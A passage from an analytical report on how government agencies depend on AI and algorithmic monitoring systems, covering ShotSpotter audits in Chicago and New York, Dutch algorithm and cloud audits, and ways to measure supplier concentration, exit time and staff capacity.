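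The CDC paid for this protection by running a full surveillance system alongside Google's free service, which seemed to do the same job faster. But the CDC used Google's service only as an extra source and never in its official count, so it had no savings to give up by keeping its own system. A benefits office that buys a fraud system to employ fewer investigators would find it much harder to keep the old method going.

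### What five unlike cases can support

| Case | What the agency lost or risked | Time to replace or correct | Whether people could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | A model, and the agents and workflows built on it | About 7 months, using other models | For small tasks, but probably not at the pace of the war |
| Palantir in New York | Past analysis in a usable form | Replacement ready before the exit | Probably, with some work to redo |
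| Canada's alert network | International alerts | More than a year | Yes, once they had permission |
| MiDAS in Michigan | Reliable decisions about fraud | Nearly 2 years | Partly, with a third fewer staff |
| Google Flu Trends | Faster estimates | None needed | They had never stopped |

Agencies seem to cope better when they keep people who can do the work, or at least check it, without the system. The CDC had such people and came to little harm. Michigan let many of its people go and harmed the public it served more than any of the other agencies did. Canada is a partial exception, because its analysts were in place and the alerts still stopped, which suggests that staff need the authority to act as well as the skill. The Pentagon managed with few people to spare because other companies could supply a similar model, so a competitive market can partly replace reserve staff.

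Five cases can't establish any of this, partly because they differ in too many other ways. MiDAS could take money from people directly, while Google Flu Trends only published a number. The Michigan errors might still have done more harm than those of Google Flu Trends even if Michigan had kept all its staff and the CDC had closed its network. The failures also had different causes: a political dispute, a quarrel over file formats, a management rule, and two systems that were often wrong.

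As with cheap contracts, journalists report problems more often than successes, so an agency that dismissed its experts and managed well afterwards would probably go unreported. Even among police forces that gave up a system, New York is unusual because it had another one ready. Chicago had no replacement in place when it ended its gunshot-detection contract in 2024.

A more convincing test would compare agencies that do the same job with the same software but kept different numbers of staff. State unemployment agencies are good candidates because they do similar work under shared federal rules, and many have replaced old computer systems. Researchers could record how many experienced investigators each agency kept, then measure how long the agency took to notice and correct a wave of wrong decisions.

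## Findings of auditors and official reviews

Public auditors can often obtain the records needed for such a comparison. Chicago's inspector general can issue subpoenas, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). New York City's comptroller audits departments under the city's charter and must register their contracts. The Netherlands Court of Audit examines ministries and reports to parliament.

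Auditors usually start with a standard the agency is supposed to meet, such as a contract target or a government policy. They collect records, compare them with the standard, and publish the result with the agency's reply. None of the audits below ended with an order to switch off a system. These audits influence agencies mainly by giving politicians and the public facts that the agency hadn't collected or hadn't published.

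### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter, which uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire, is probably the most thoroughly audited AI monitoring system. Software picks out sounds that might be gunshots and locates their source from the times and angles at which they reached several sensors. An employee of the supplier, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

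Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter in 2018. The city based the deal on a contract that Louisville had awarded after a public tender, and held no competition of its own. In December 2020, eight months before the contract was due to end, the city extended it by two years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) came out the following August, too late to inform that decision.

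The inspector general's staff examined all 50,176 alerts that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021, nearly 100 a day. They looked up what officers had recorded after each one:

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Another crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| No crime | 36,326 | 72.4% |
| Nothing recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

If the alerts with no recorded outcome resembled the rest, 10.9% of all alerts would have evidence of gun crime. The inspector general counted every homicide as gun-related, so this figure may be slightly too high.

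The staff also tried to find out how often officers stopped somebody after an alert. They matched 1,056 alerts to reports of stops, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. But the records were poor. In 80% of the matches, officers had written only the last five digits of a ten-digit event number, so the staff had to reconstruct the rest. Officers had filed other stops under a different number.

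The inspector general concluded that alerts rarely led to documented evidence of a gun crime and that the available data didn't clearly show the system's value. The office made no recommendations, but warned that bad record-keeping might make it impossible to judge whether the system was worth the money.

The reviewers sampled 72 police reports of stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop or search someone. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. The sample is small, but it suggests that a monitoring system can change how staff treat people even when it hasn't flagged anything.

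### The same system in New York

New York's police had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023. The New York City Comptroller published its *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* in 2024. It is more useful than Chicago's report for studying dependence because it also covers the contract, response times and the police's plans for renewal.

When the police renewed the contract in 2021, they added a performance target of 90%, using this formula:

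score = alerts / (alerts + shootings the system missed + shootings it wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the supplier sent 105 alerts, and police learned of 25 shootings it had missed and 5 it had wrongly dismissed. Its score was 105 out of 135, or 78%, well below the target.

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone had fired a gun, so false alerts raise the score. It resembles recall, the share of real events that a system catches, but doesn't measure it. With another 165 false alerts that month, the supplier would have scored 270 / 300 = 90% and met its target. The comptroller didn't accuse the supplier of sending extra alerts to raise its score, but the contract gave the supplier no reason to avoid false ones.

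The highest citywide confirmation rate in any month the auditors sampled was 20%. At that rate, Manhattan's 105 alerts in February 2022 would include 21 confirmed shootings. The system missed another 30, so it would have detected only 41% of confirmed shootings. This figure is pessimistic because February was Manhattan's worst month of 2022 and some unconfirmed alerts were presumably real gunfire, but it shows how much the contract's definition matters. The system met the target in the other boroughs in 2022, and in all five in the first half of 2023.

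The auditors checked what share of alerts police had confirmed as shootings in each of eight months. They started with July 2022, which had the lowest performance score, and September 2022, the most recent month available at the time. Police had confirmed 20% of the alerts in July and 17% in September. They then added January to June 2023, when the monthly rate was between 8% and 13%. The auditors did not choose the months at random, so the results may not hold for the whole contract.

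In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, decided that 47 (5%) were something else, such as firecrackers, and couldn't determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours on alerts they didn't confirm as shootings, or twice that if two officers went each time. The police don't track this time, so the auditors had to match two databases by hand.

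The police argued that the system's main benefit was a faster response. According to publicly available figures, officers arrived about five minutes sooner after a gunshot alert than after a 911 call, but those 911 calls covered many kinds of emergency. When the auditors looked only at calls about outdoor gunfire, the difference was 1 minute and 38 seconds. The police replied that callers may also wait before they call 911, a delay neither side can measure.

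### Whether an unconfirmed alert is a false one

SoundThinking objects to treating unconfirmed alerts as mistakes. The company's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that officers may arrive late, a gunman may pick up his shell casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. It also points out that the inspector general studied a period of pandemic and unrest. The company puts the rate of false alerts at 0.5% across all its customers over four years and attributes the figure to Edgeworth Analytics, which it describes as an independent firm.

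The company is right that a lack of evidence doesn't prove an alert false, since many bullets hit nothing an officer would notice in half an hour at night. But the same problem affects the company's own figure, because an officer who finds nothing usually can't show there was no gunshot.

In one month in New York, police identified 47 of 940 alerts as false, and another 771 were unsettled. On these figures, the share of false alerts was between 5%, if all the unsettled alerts were real gunfire, and 87%, if none were. Even the lower limit is ten times the supplier's rate of 0.5%. One month in one city could be unusual, and officers may sometimes have mistaken gunfire for fireworks, so this doesn't disprove the company's average, but it makes that average hard to use as an estimate for New York.

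Neither audit tested the sensors directly. Firing blanks at known times and places would measure how often the system misses a shot. Playing its human reviewers unlabeled recordings of known gunfire and fireworks would measure how often they raise a false alert. These tests would avoid the dispute over shell casings.

The company made a similar complaint about New York, saying that the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, called themselves "mystified" by the audit and pointed to a 50% rise in shootings in one week of June 2024 compared with the year before. A rise in shootings makes an effective detector more valuable, but it is not evidence that ShotSpotter is effective.

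### What a city loses when it switches off the sensors

In New York, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 had no matching 911 call. At that rate, the city would learn of about 400 fewer confirmed shootings a year without its gunshot sensors. For the other 89 shootings that month, officers would have arrived a minute or two later. The 2021 renewal cost about $7.3 million a year, or roughly $18,000 for each of those 400 shootings, not counting officers' time. Whether that is good value depends on how many of the 400 had a victim who needed help.

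The true loss could be larger, because some of the unsettled alerts were probably real shots that nobody reported either. The inspector general cites a 2016 Brookings study in which only 12.4% of gunfire in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call, compared with 73% of confirmed shootings in New York. But the Brookings estimate relies on ShotSpotter's own data to count the gunfire. If many of those alerts were false, 12.4% is too low, because the count includes shots that never happened. New York's 73% is probably too high, because shootings that prompt a 911 call are more likely to be confirmed.

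The loss could also be smaller if people stop calling because they expect the sensors to alert the police. After St Louis installed ShotSpotter, 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30%, according to a 2020 study that the inspector general cites. If residents were relying on the sensors, the city's old source of information had weakened, much as staff lose skills they no longer practise. Residents might start calling again after the sensors were removed, but this could take a while, especially if the city didn't tell them about the removal.

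SoundThinking says that in the period Chicago's inspector general studied, its system alerted police to more than 800 gunshot victims and more than 150 homicides that nobody had reported to 911. Police recorded only 242 homicides after alerts in that period, so by the company's figure, nobody called about more than 60% of them. That share seems surprisingly high compared with New York, where 27% of all confirmed shootings had no call. Chicago's officers often filed one event under several numbers, so some of the missing calls may be in another record.

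Chicago's contract was due to expire in February 2024 (WBEZ, 2024). Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned against renewing it, and the city stopped using the system that year without a replacement. The inspector general's findings helped the critics, as did a study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, which found that nearly 86% of police responses to alerts led to no report of a crime. Both came after a Chicago officer killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. It is hard to say how much the audit contributed to the decision.

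Chicago's exit shows that a large police force could stop using the system. Its contract allowed it to leave, and people could still call 911 because the police had kept the call centre. It is harder to establish whether the city is worse off. Without sensors, officers will find fewer shell casings in empty streets, so the number of confirmed shootings could fall even if there is just as much gunfire. Hospital records of gunshot wounds are a better measure because doctors treat victims regardless of how the police learned of the shooting. Researchers could check whether victims now arrive later or die more often.

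Earlier research gives some reason to expect a small effect on crime. The St Louis study found no significant reduction in crime after the sensors were installed. A 2021 study of 68 large urban counties, which the inspector general also cites, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. But sensors usually cover only part of a county, so a benefit in a few neighbourhoods could easily be too small to show up in the county average. SoundThinking says the system's greatest use is saving lives, and crime rates are a poor measure of that.

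### New York's renewal

New York's comptroller recommended that the police not renew the contract in December 2024 unless they first evaluated the system more thoroughly. The police disagreed, saying that losing the system might endanger the public and that an evaluation before the renewal was "not feasible". The auditors replied that almost six months remained. They had also discussed the main findings with the police at a meeting in November 2023, more than a year before the contract ended.

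The police said losing the system would be dangerous, but they weren't collecting the data that could have shown its value. They may have been right about the danger. Even so, an agency has little bargaining power left when it has no time to check whether a product works and has told the supplier it can't do without it.

In February 2025 the New York City Comptroller declined to register the ShotSpotter contract renewal because it included an option for an extra year that the city's procurement rules didn't permit (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). The system's accuracy played no part in the decision. An auditor who also registers contracts can therefore delay one, but perhaps only for a fault in the paperwork.

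### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no agreed requirements for algorithms, a problem that American auditors had partly avoided. The Netherlands Court of Audit therefore wrote its own for *Understanding Algorithms* (2021) and recommended that the government turn them into practical quality standards. The algorithms examined for that first report weren't black boxes, so auditors could analyse how they worked.

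The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the auditors' framework from the previous year to nine algorithms at nine organisations. The algorithms ranged from simple ones, such as software that finds the right address for a traffic fine, to more complex ones that help award housing benefit or judge whether someone is fit to drive. The auditors looked at who was responsible for each algorithm, how well the organisation controlled its performance, whether it checked for bias, and how it protected data.

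Three of the nine Dutch government algorithms audited met all the basic requirements. The auditors had picked algorithms that affected many people and carried a high risk, so it doesn't follow that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. Some of the failures were ordinary IT problems. For example, six organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

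The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office couldn't independently verify that its algorithm assessed the quality of passport photographs correctly, so it couldn't rule out discrimination. It would have been no better able to assess a replacement from the supplier.

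The police's Criminality Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crime is likely, was the system most like the others in this section. The police didn't check it for bias, which matters because patrols find crime where they are sent, just as investigators find the kinds of fraud that their system flags.

The auditors also described what happened when the Social Insurance Bank, which runs the state pension, stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The bank could manage without it, but its civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, so they may have missed some fraud. The auditors treated this as a risk in its own right, which is unusual because most discussions of risky algorithms assume that switching them off is the safe choice.

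By 2024 the court had moved from examining single algorithms to counting AI systems across central government. The 70 organisations it asked reported 433 systems, 167 of them still experimental, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that around half hadn't been through a proper risk assessment and only 5% were in the public register of algorithms. Not every system has to be registered, so the 5% isn't a compliance rate.

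About 88% of the organisations used three or fewer AI systems, while the police had 23. An organisation with two or three systems will struggle to justify hiring someone who can test them. Sharing a specialist with other organisations might work better, though the specialist would then know less about each one's work.

In February 2026, Dutch justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using algorithms full of errors to assess whether prisoners would reoffend (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

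### Whether Dutch ministries could leave their cloud suppliers

The Dutch audit that dealt most directly with dependence, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025), was about cloud computing, which many AI monitoring systems run on. Ministries listed 1,588 cloud services for the audit but couldn't say whether 411 of them (26%) ran on a public cloud, which many customers share, or on a private one.

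Of 700 public cloud services identified in the Dutch government, 126 were described as "material", meaning an organisation needed them for its main work, such as collecting taxes. Dutch policy required a risk assessment before an organisation started using a material service, but 84 of the 126 (67%) had none. More than half of the material services came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

A ministry with no risk assessment may still have a good, undocumented alternative to its supplier. But one that has never considered what would happen if the supplier failed is unlikely to have prepared for it.

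The auditors then examined three contracts in detail, for Microsoft's office software, the national weather service's systems, and a customer contact centre in healthcare. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Het Rijk in de cloud* (2025), explains the three criteria they used. *Continuity* requires that public services don't depend too heavily on particular IT suppliers and that the government can use alternatives or switch. The other two criteria were control over the government's own data and protection of confidential information. The auditors concluded that the ministries had done too little to safeguard any of the three in these contracts.

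This was partly because the ministries didn't fully know what they had signed. The terms were spread over several agreements, often with an internal IT organisation and subcontractors between the ministry and the supplier, and few people in the ministries knew them well. Even an excellent exit clause is of little use if nobody remembers it exists. The auditors advised the government to consider realistic European alternatives and an exit strategy it could carry out.

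Some ministries told the auditors that suppliers increasingly offered their software only through a public cloud, which limited the ministries' choice. More than half of the ministries had allowed public cloud use in their own policies before the government's overall policy permitted it in 2022.

The government had also been slow to learn how concentrated its purchases were. Its internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, found in *Bevindingen onderzoeksopdracht 'Evaluatie public cloudbeleid Rijksoverheid'* that ministries hadn't reported their cloud use directly to the central IT office in 2023, and that the office instead relied on information the Court of Audit had collected for its own investigation.

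The minister responsible accepted the main conclusion, and the government planned to revise its policy. Critics quoted by Computable said that the lack of standard exit strategies could threaten the continuity of government work. The tax administration still decided to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud. Junior minister Eugène Heijnen told parliament that no European alternative met the technical, legal and functional requirements, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*. If he is right, a better risk assessment would have documented the tax administration's dependence but not reduced it.

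### What suppliers keep private

Researchers without an auditor's powers have had more trouble getting information from suppliers. Fergusson (2023) collected state governments' AI contracts through public records requests and contract databases for *Outsourced & Automated*, a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group. He found that suppliers routinely used trade-secret law and contract terms to withhold information about how their systems worked, even when disclosing it could have reduced harm. Agencies and the people affected then could not correct the systems' errors.

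The study is three years old, defines AI broadly enough to include simple rules for checking who qualifies for a benefit, and aimed to identify trends rather than count every contract. But it gives some idea of the vendor concentration that auditors of a single agency would miss. Thomson Reuters offered its benefit-fraud software to 42 states. Nine states, including Michigan, screened unemployment claims with a system from the consulting firm Deloitte. In Ohio in 2021, an employee of a Deloitte subcontractor got into that system and removed fraud flags for money. A state auditor who found a fault in such a product would have good reason to warn the other states that use it.

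### What the auditors did and didn't test

The four main audits differed a good deal in what they tested:

| Audit | Accuracy | Ability to leave | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | Share of alerts with evidence of gun crime | Not tested | Incomplete police records |
| ShotSpotter in New York | Share of alerts confirmed, and known misses | Not tested | Police didn't record later confirmations |
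| Nine Dutch algorithms | Whether organisations controlled performance | Noted the effects of one withdrawal | One office couldn't check its own algorithm |
| Dutch cloud services | Not relevant | Tested in three contracts | Ministries didn't know their own services and terms |

Four audits, two of them of the same product, are too few to show how often auditors in general test these things. None of the four estimated a monitoring system's miss rate from an independent sample. New York's auditors came closest, but they could count only the missed shootings that police had learned about in some other way.

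Agencies' poor records hindered these auditors more than suppliers' secrecy did. The clearest exception was in New York, where the auditors couldn't fully verify the placement of SoundThinking's sensors because the company doesn't tell even the police exactly where they are. The company adopted that rule after an outside privacy review, to make the sensors' microphones harder to misuse. In Chicago, the inspector general took most of the technical description of the system from public documents.

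This might mean that an auditor's legal powers overcome the secrecy that Fergusson encountered. It could equally mean that the auditors seldom asked for what suppliers guard most closely, such as the model or its training data. An auditor who only needs to know how many alerts led to a confirmed shooting can find out from police files.

Auditors probably test a system's accuracy more often than an agency's ability to leave its supplier because they need a standard to audit against. New York's contract had a performance target, albeit a badly designed one, but the auditors cited no requirement that the police be able to manage without the system. The Dutch auditors could test continuity because they had made it one of their criteria. British MPs had no such standard when they examined the NHS's dependence on Palantir in June 2026, and relied mainly on testimony. If no rule requires an agency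 to be able to leave its supplier, an auditor can report that the agency has no exit plan but will find it harder to say that the agency has done anything wrong.

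## How an agency's dependence is measured

Most ready-made indicators of dependence come from financial regulators, who designed them for banks and insurers, and from the EU, which designed its own to choose cloud suppliers. A police force or benefits office would have to adapt them to find out whether it could manage without its AI monitoring system.

The longest list of indicators of dependence is in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025. Many of the 28 that responded asked firms about their use of outside AI suppliers, but only a few asked how critical the AI services were. The Board found little evidence that authorities were assessing in depth how easily firms could replace those services.

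### How critical the function is

The Financial Stability Board treats an AI service as critical if its failure could seriously impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. A public agency could estimate how long it can go without each system before someone is seriously harmed. That might be less than an hour for an air-defence unit's radar but a month for fraud alerts. The agency can then compare this time with how long it would need to replace the system.

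The weakness of this measure is that organisations usually rate themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarised by the Financial Stability Board, UK financial firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI applications as highly material. That may be accurate, since firms use a lot of AI for minor tasks. But a firm that expects closer supervision of its critical systems has a reason to rate them lower. An agency defending a contract renewal has a reason to rate its system higher, as New York's police had with their gunshot sensors.

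Ratings also go out of date. A fraud system that an office bought to help 40 investigators becomes more critical as those investigators leave, even if the software never changes.

### Concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Suppose three companies supply 50%, 30% and 20% of a government's AI monitoring:

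index = 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

A single supplier would give the maximum of 10,000, and three equal ones would give about 3,333. Now suppose that all three companies run their software on the same cloud. One company then has the whole of that layer:

index for the cloud layer = 100² = 10,000

An outage at the cloud company could stop all three systems at once. The government therefore needs to calculate the index separately for each layer, which means finding out who supplies its suppliers.

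Whoever calculates the shares also has to decide what they are shares of. If they are shares of spending, an expensive document-sorting system will count for more than a cheap system that warns of epidemics. One of the Financial Stability Board's indicators avoids this problem by counting how many critical services rely on the same supplier, or on closely connected ones.

The index describes a market, not the position of any one customer. If ten agencies of equal size each use a different supplier, the index is only 1,000, but all ten may be unable to switch. An agency with a single supplier, however, may be able to replace it in a week. The Financial Stability Board also warns that having too many suppliers makes a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

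### What separate reviews miss

An agency that reviews only its own supplier can't see how many other agencies depend on the same company, or on the cloud provider that company uses. The government could therefore be badly exposed to a single failure even if every agency's review is accurate.

An exit plan that looks sensible when reviewed on its own can take far longer than expected if many agencies plan to move to the same supplier. Suppose 20 agencies use one supplier, and each has a plan to move to the same rival in 300 days. If the rival has only enough engineers to move two agencies at a time, moving all 20 would take 3,000 days, so the last two would not finish moving for more than eight years.

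The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities combine data from many firms to see concentration across the whole system. The EU already collects such data under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the register's format. Direct suppliers have rank 1, and subcontractors have higher numbers the further they are from the firm. Companies in the register have standard identification codes, so a regulator can recognise the same subcontractor in different banks' registers. European supervisors use the data each year to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system.

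A government could keep a similar register for its own agencies. Three rows of it might look like this:

| Agency | Function | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Fraud alerts | Supplier A | Cloud X |
| Border force | Passenger checks | Supplier B | Cloud X |
| Health agency | Outbreak alerts | Supplier C | Cloud X |

Each agency would know only its own row, but anyone with the whole table could see that all three functions rely on Cloud X.

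Such a register would still have gaps. The European Commission requires firms to list only those subcontractors that underpin critical or important functions, so a firm that misjudges what is critical can also leave out a supplier. A register of contracts may also miss open-source software and pre-trained models, which the Financial Stability Board notes often come without a formal contract. Agencies can report only what they know, which would be a problem for the Dutch ministries that couldn't say what kind of cloud they used.

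The data can also be out of date. Fewer than half of the financial authorities in the Financial Stability Board's survey collected AI data every year, and none collected it more often. A change like the Pentagon's move from one AI model to several, which took about seven months, could start and finish between two surveys.

### Substitutability

The Financial Stability Board suggests judging how easily firms could replace an AI service by the number of competing suppliers, the price and performance of their products, and the estimated cost and time of switching. It also suggests counting the firms that use *vertically integrated* systems, in which one company supplies several layers. These systems are often convenient and fast, but they can make it harder to replace one layer and keep the rest.

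The total number of suppliers can understate an agency's dependence, so the agency should count only those that could legally and practically do its work. In early March 2026 many companies sold language models, but only Anthropic had one on the Pentagon's classified networks. Public rankings of AI models can also mislead, because a model that does well on general questions may be poor at spotting a forged payslip.

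A fairer comparison would test the current system and a possible replacement on the same past cases. The cases would have to include frauds that the current system didn't flag, or the comparison would favour that system.

Burnat and Davidson, whose model links lock-in to weaker checking, also propose ways to measure lock-in from an agency's records, including counting the customised models, prompts and software connections that work with only one supplier, and recording how often agencies switch suppliers or reopen a contract to competition. An agency can count its prompts and connections without the supplier's help, but one connection may take five minutes to replace and another six months, so the total is only a rough guide to lock-in. Switching rates are as ambiguous as they were in the old mainframe records.

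### Time to exit

Suppose a supplier can end its contract with an agency by giving 90 days' notice. Moving the data to a replacement takes 120 days, and certifying the new system then takes another 180:

time to exit = 120 + 180 = 300 days

time without cover = 300 − 90 = 210 days

A benefits office that can manage without alerts for only a month would struggle for about six months. If the office decides to leave, it can avoid the gap by starting work on a replacement 210 days before it gives notice. If the supplier suddenly goes bankrupt, there may be no notice, in which case the gap is the full 300 days.

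The result depends on which steps can overlap. If certification can begin halfway through the data migration, the exit takes 240 days and the gap falls to 150 days. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to choose a replacement. The British government expects the procurement for a new NHS data platform to take 18 months, or about 550 days. Adding that to the example would lengthen the gap from 210 days to 760.

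Estimates of how long each step takes are often uncertain, so a range is better than a single number. For example, one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for Claude would take far longer than the Pentagon says the whole move took. Claude kept working during the move, so the Pentagon needed a long time to replace it but spent little or no time without a working system. An agency should record both the time it needs to replace a system and any time it would spend without one.

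### Cost of exit

The cost of exit covers the rest of the switching cost, which is the money an agency spends and the output it loses when it moves. In the earlier pricing example, leaving cost 15 million and a rival charged 10 million a year, so moving would cost the agency as much as 18 months of the rival's fees.

That ratio helps compare contracts of different sizes, but the estimate behind it may be biased, because the current supplier has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of leaving and a rival to understate it. An agency needs someone on its own staff who can judge both suppliers' estimates.

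Some costs also fall outside the agency's budget. If a benefits office pays claims late while changing systems, claimants bear much of the cost. An agency that counts only its own spending will underestimate the cost of leaving and may choose a cheap, abrupt exit over a slower one that would be better for the public.

An agency can often move its data faster by spending more on engineers, but it may be unable to pay for faster certification. A plan that gives separate figures for time and cost should specify whether the agency can achieve both at once.

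### Independent evidence of accuracy

An agency can't tell what it would lose by giving up a system if it doesn't know how accurate the system is. Burnat and Davidson suggest comparing the performance a supplier reports with what independent testers measure. In one month in New York, even the lowest estimate of ShotSpotter's false alerts was ten times the supplier's figure.

Where nobody has independently tested a system, an assessor can still check whether anybody could. Burnat and Davidson list indicators such as audit clauses in contracts, limits on how many queries a tester may send, and restrictions on publishing results. They also ask whether regulators can test a system without the supplier's permission, and whether they have the staff and money to do so.

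These indicators describe access, not accuracy. An agency could have an excellent audit clause and never use it. An audit can also be mostly for show, as Burnat and Davidson warn, because the auditor and the supplier may both benefit from looking rigorous. A more informative record would include when an independent tester last tested the system, who chose the cases, whether those cases included ones the system hadn't flagged, and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result.

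### How much of the work people could do

Neither the Financial Stability Board's table of indicators for supplier dependence nor Burnat and Davidson's table includes how much of the work staff could do by hand. This seems a serious omission for public agencies, because a human team may be the only substitute available at short notice.

Suppose the benefits office still has 18 of its original 40 investigators, and each can clear 25 cases a day:

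daily capacity = 18 × 25 = 450 cases

share of alerts = 450 / 2,000 = 22.5%

At this rate, staff would leave 1,550 of each day's 2,000 alerts unread. Even the office's original 40 investigators would have cleared only 1,000 a day at the same speed, so the remaining 18 can do 45% of what the office could do before it bought the system. An agency should probably report this figure along with the 22.5% of current alerts its staff can clear, since the 22.5% alone makes the loss of staff look worse than it is.

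Even the 45% could be too optimistic. It is right only if investigators still work as fast and as well as they used to, and they may have lost skill. It also counts cases cleared rather than fraud found. When the system is off there are no alerts to clear, so investigators have to choose their own cases, and nobody knows how often they will choose well. They might do better than the 45% if they concentrate on the largest claims, but the only way to find out is to run a test.

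### Whether to combine the measures into a score

A minister comparing 50 agencies will probably want one number for each. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) gives each cloud service a number and a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 means exclusive control by companies or governments outside the EU, and level 4 means complete EU control. The Commission used the framework in a tender for cloud services for EU institutions and awarded a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026 (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026).

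The score is a weighted average of eight objectives. The European Commission gives them these weights:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic (such as ownership and financing) | 15% |
| Operational (such as ease of migration and local skills) | 15% |
| Technology (such as open standards) | 15% |
| Legal | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

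A supplier that gets zero on the operational objective and full marks on everything else would still score 85%. An agency that saw only the score might not realise it could be stuck with that supplier.

The framework also sets minimum levels to prevent this. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, and that this level takes precedence over the score. The tender required at least level 2, and the score only ranked the offers that passed. Minimum levels seem sensible for assessing dependence too, because a cheap exit doesn't help an air-defence unit if it takes too long.

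The weights can still determine which acceptable offer wins. Suppose supplier A gets full marks for its supply chain and half marks on the operational objective, supplier B gets half marks for its supply chain and full marks on the operational objective, and they tie on everything else. On those two objectives, A gets 20 + 7.5 = 27.5 points and B gets 10 + 15 = 25. If the two weights were swapped, B would win. An agency that cares most about being able to move its work might reasonably prefer B.

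CISPE, a trade body for cloud companies, objects to the score altogether. In *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025), it argues that a service is either sovereign or not, and criticises the score as an "average of weighted averages". CISPE promotes a competing framework, so it isn't a neutral critic. According to ITPro's *New framework allows EU firms to check if 'sovereign' cloud services are truly sovereign*, CISPE's framework allows some non-sovereign elements where customers keep control through safeguards such as portability and independent backups.

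CISPE is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but a yes-or-no label isn't much use for measuring dependence. An agency that needs ten days to replace its supplier is much less dependent than one that needs ten months, even if neither could do it overnight. Publishing each measure separately, with a minimum for each and the reasons for choosing it, would be better.

Scoring an agency's dependence still requires judgement. The European Commission lets purchasers change the points for each answer and lets the evaluator make the final decision on a supplier's level. But if an agency publishes its points and reasons, others can see where it used judgement and recalculate the result with different weights.

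The framework mainly measures whether Europeans control a service. A European company with a proprietary data format could score well on ownership and jurisdiction and still be hard to leave. Ease of migration is only one of six factors under the operational objective, though open standards also count under the technology objective.

The European Commission learnt from the tender that Level 4 doesn't help to tell suppliers apart, because Europe's dependence on foreign chips and other hardware puts that level out of reach for now. Evaluators also had to do a lot of work to check suppliers' declarations about themselves. The Commission used 43 questions, 19 of which applied to every technical layer. For a service with six layers, those 19 alone would produce 114 answers to check. A small agency couldn't do that for every system it buys, so it would have to concentrate on the critical ones or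 share the work with others.

### Running a second system alongside the first

An agency can complete all these measures and still have an exit plan that doesn't work, because staff leave, suppliers change their data formats, and an untested plan may contain unnoticed mistakes. The best response is to test parts of the plan in practice.

One way to measure dependence is *parallel running*, in which a second system or a human team works on a sample of the main system's data. Neither side has access to the other's results until both have finished. This tests whether the agency has a usable substitute and can also help estimate what the main system misses.

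Suppose the benefits office runs a second system on 80,000 claims. Investigators check every claim that either system flagged. They confirm 60 frauds that the main system flagged and 40 that the second one flagged, with 30 frauds in both groups. The main system therefore found 30 of the second system's 40 frauds, or 75%. If the two systems' misses are independent, this is also an estimate of the main system's recall. The estimated total number of frauds is:

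60 × 40 / 30 = 80

The two systems found 70 different frauds between them, so about ten escaped both.

This takes much less work than investigating all 80,000 claims, but the two systems may not be independent. If both learned from the same past cases, they will tend to miss the same frauds, and the 75% will be too high. The office should therefore also investigate some claims that neither system flagged.

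A human team would give a more independent comparison but would take far longer. At 25 claims per person per day, reading 80,000 claims would take 3,200 person-days. A smaller set of prepared files would suit a human team better.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's flu reports showed the errors in Google's estimates, so the agency got much of the benefit of running two systems in parallel without planning a test.

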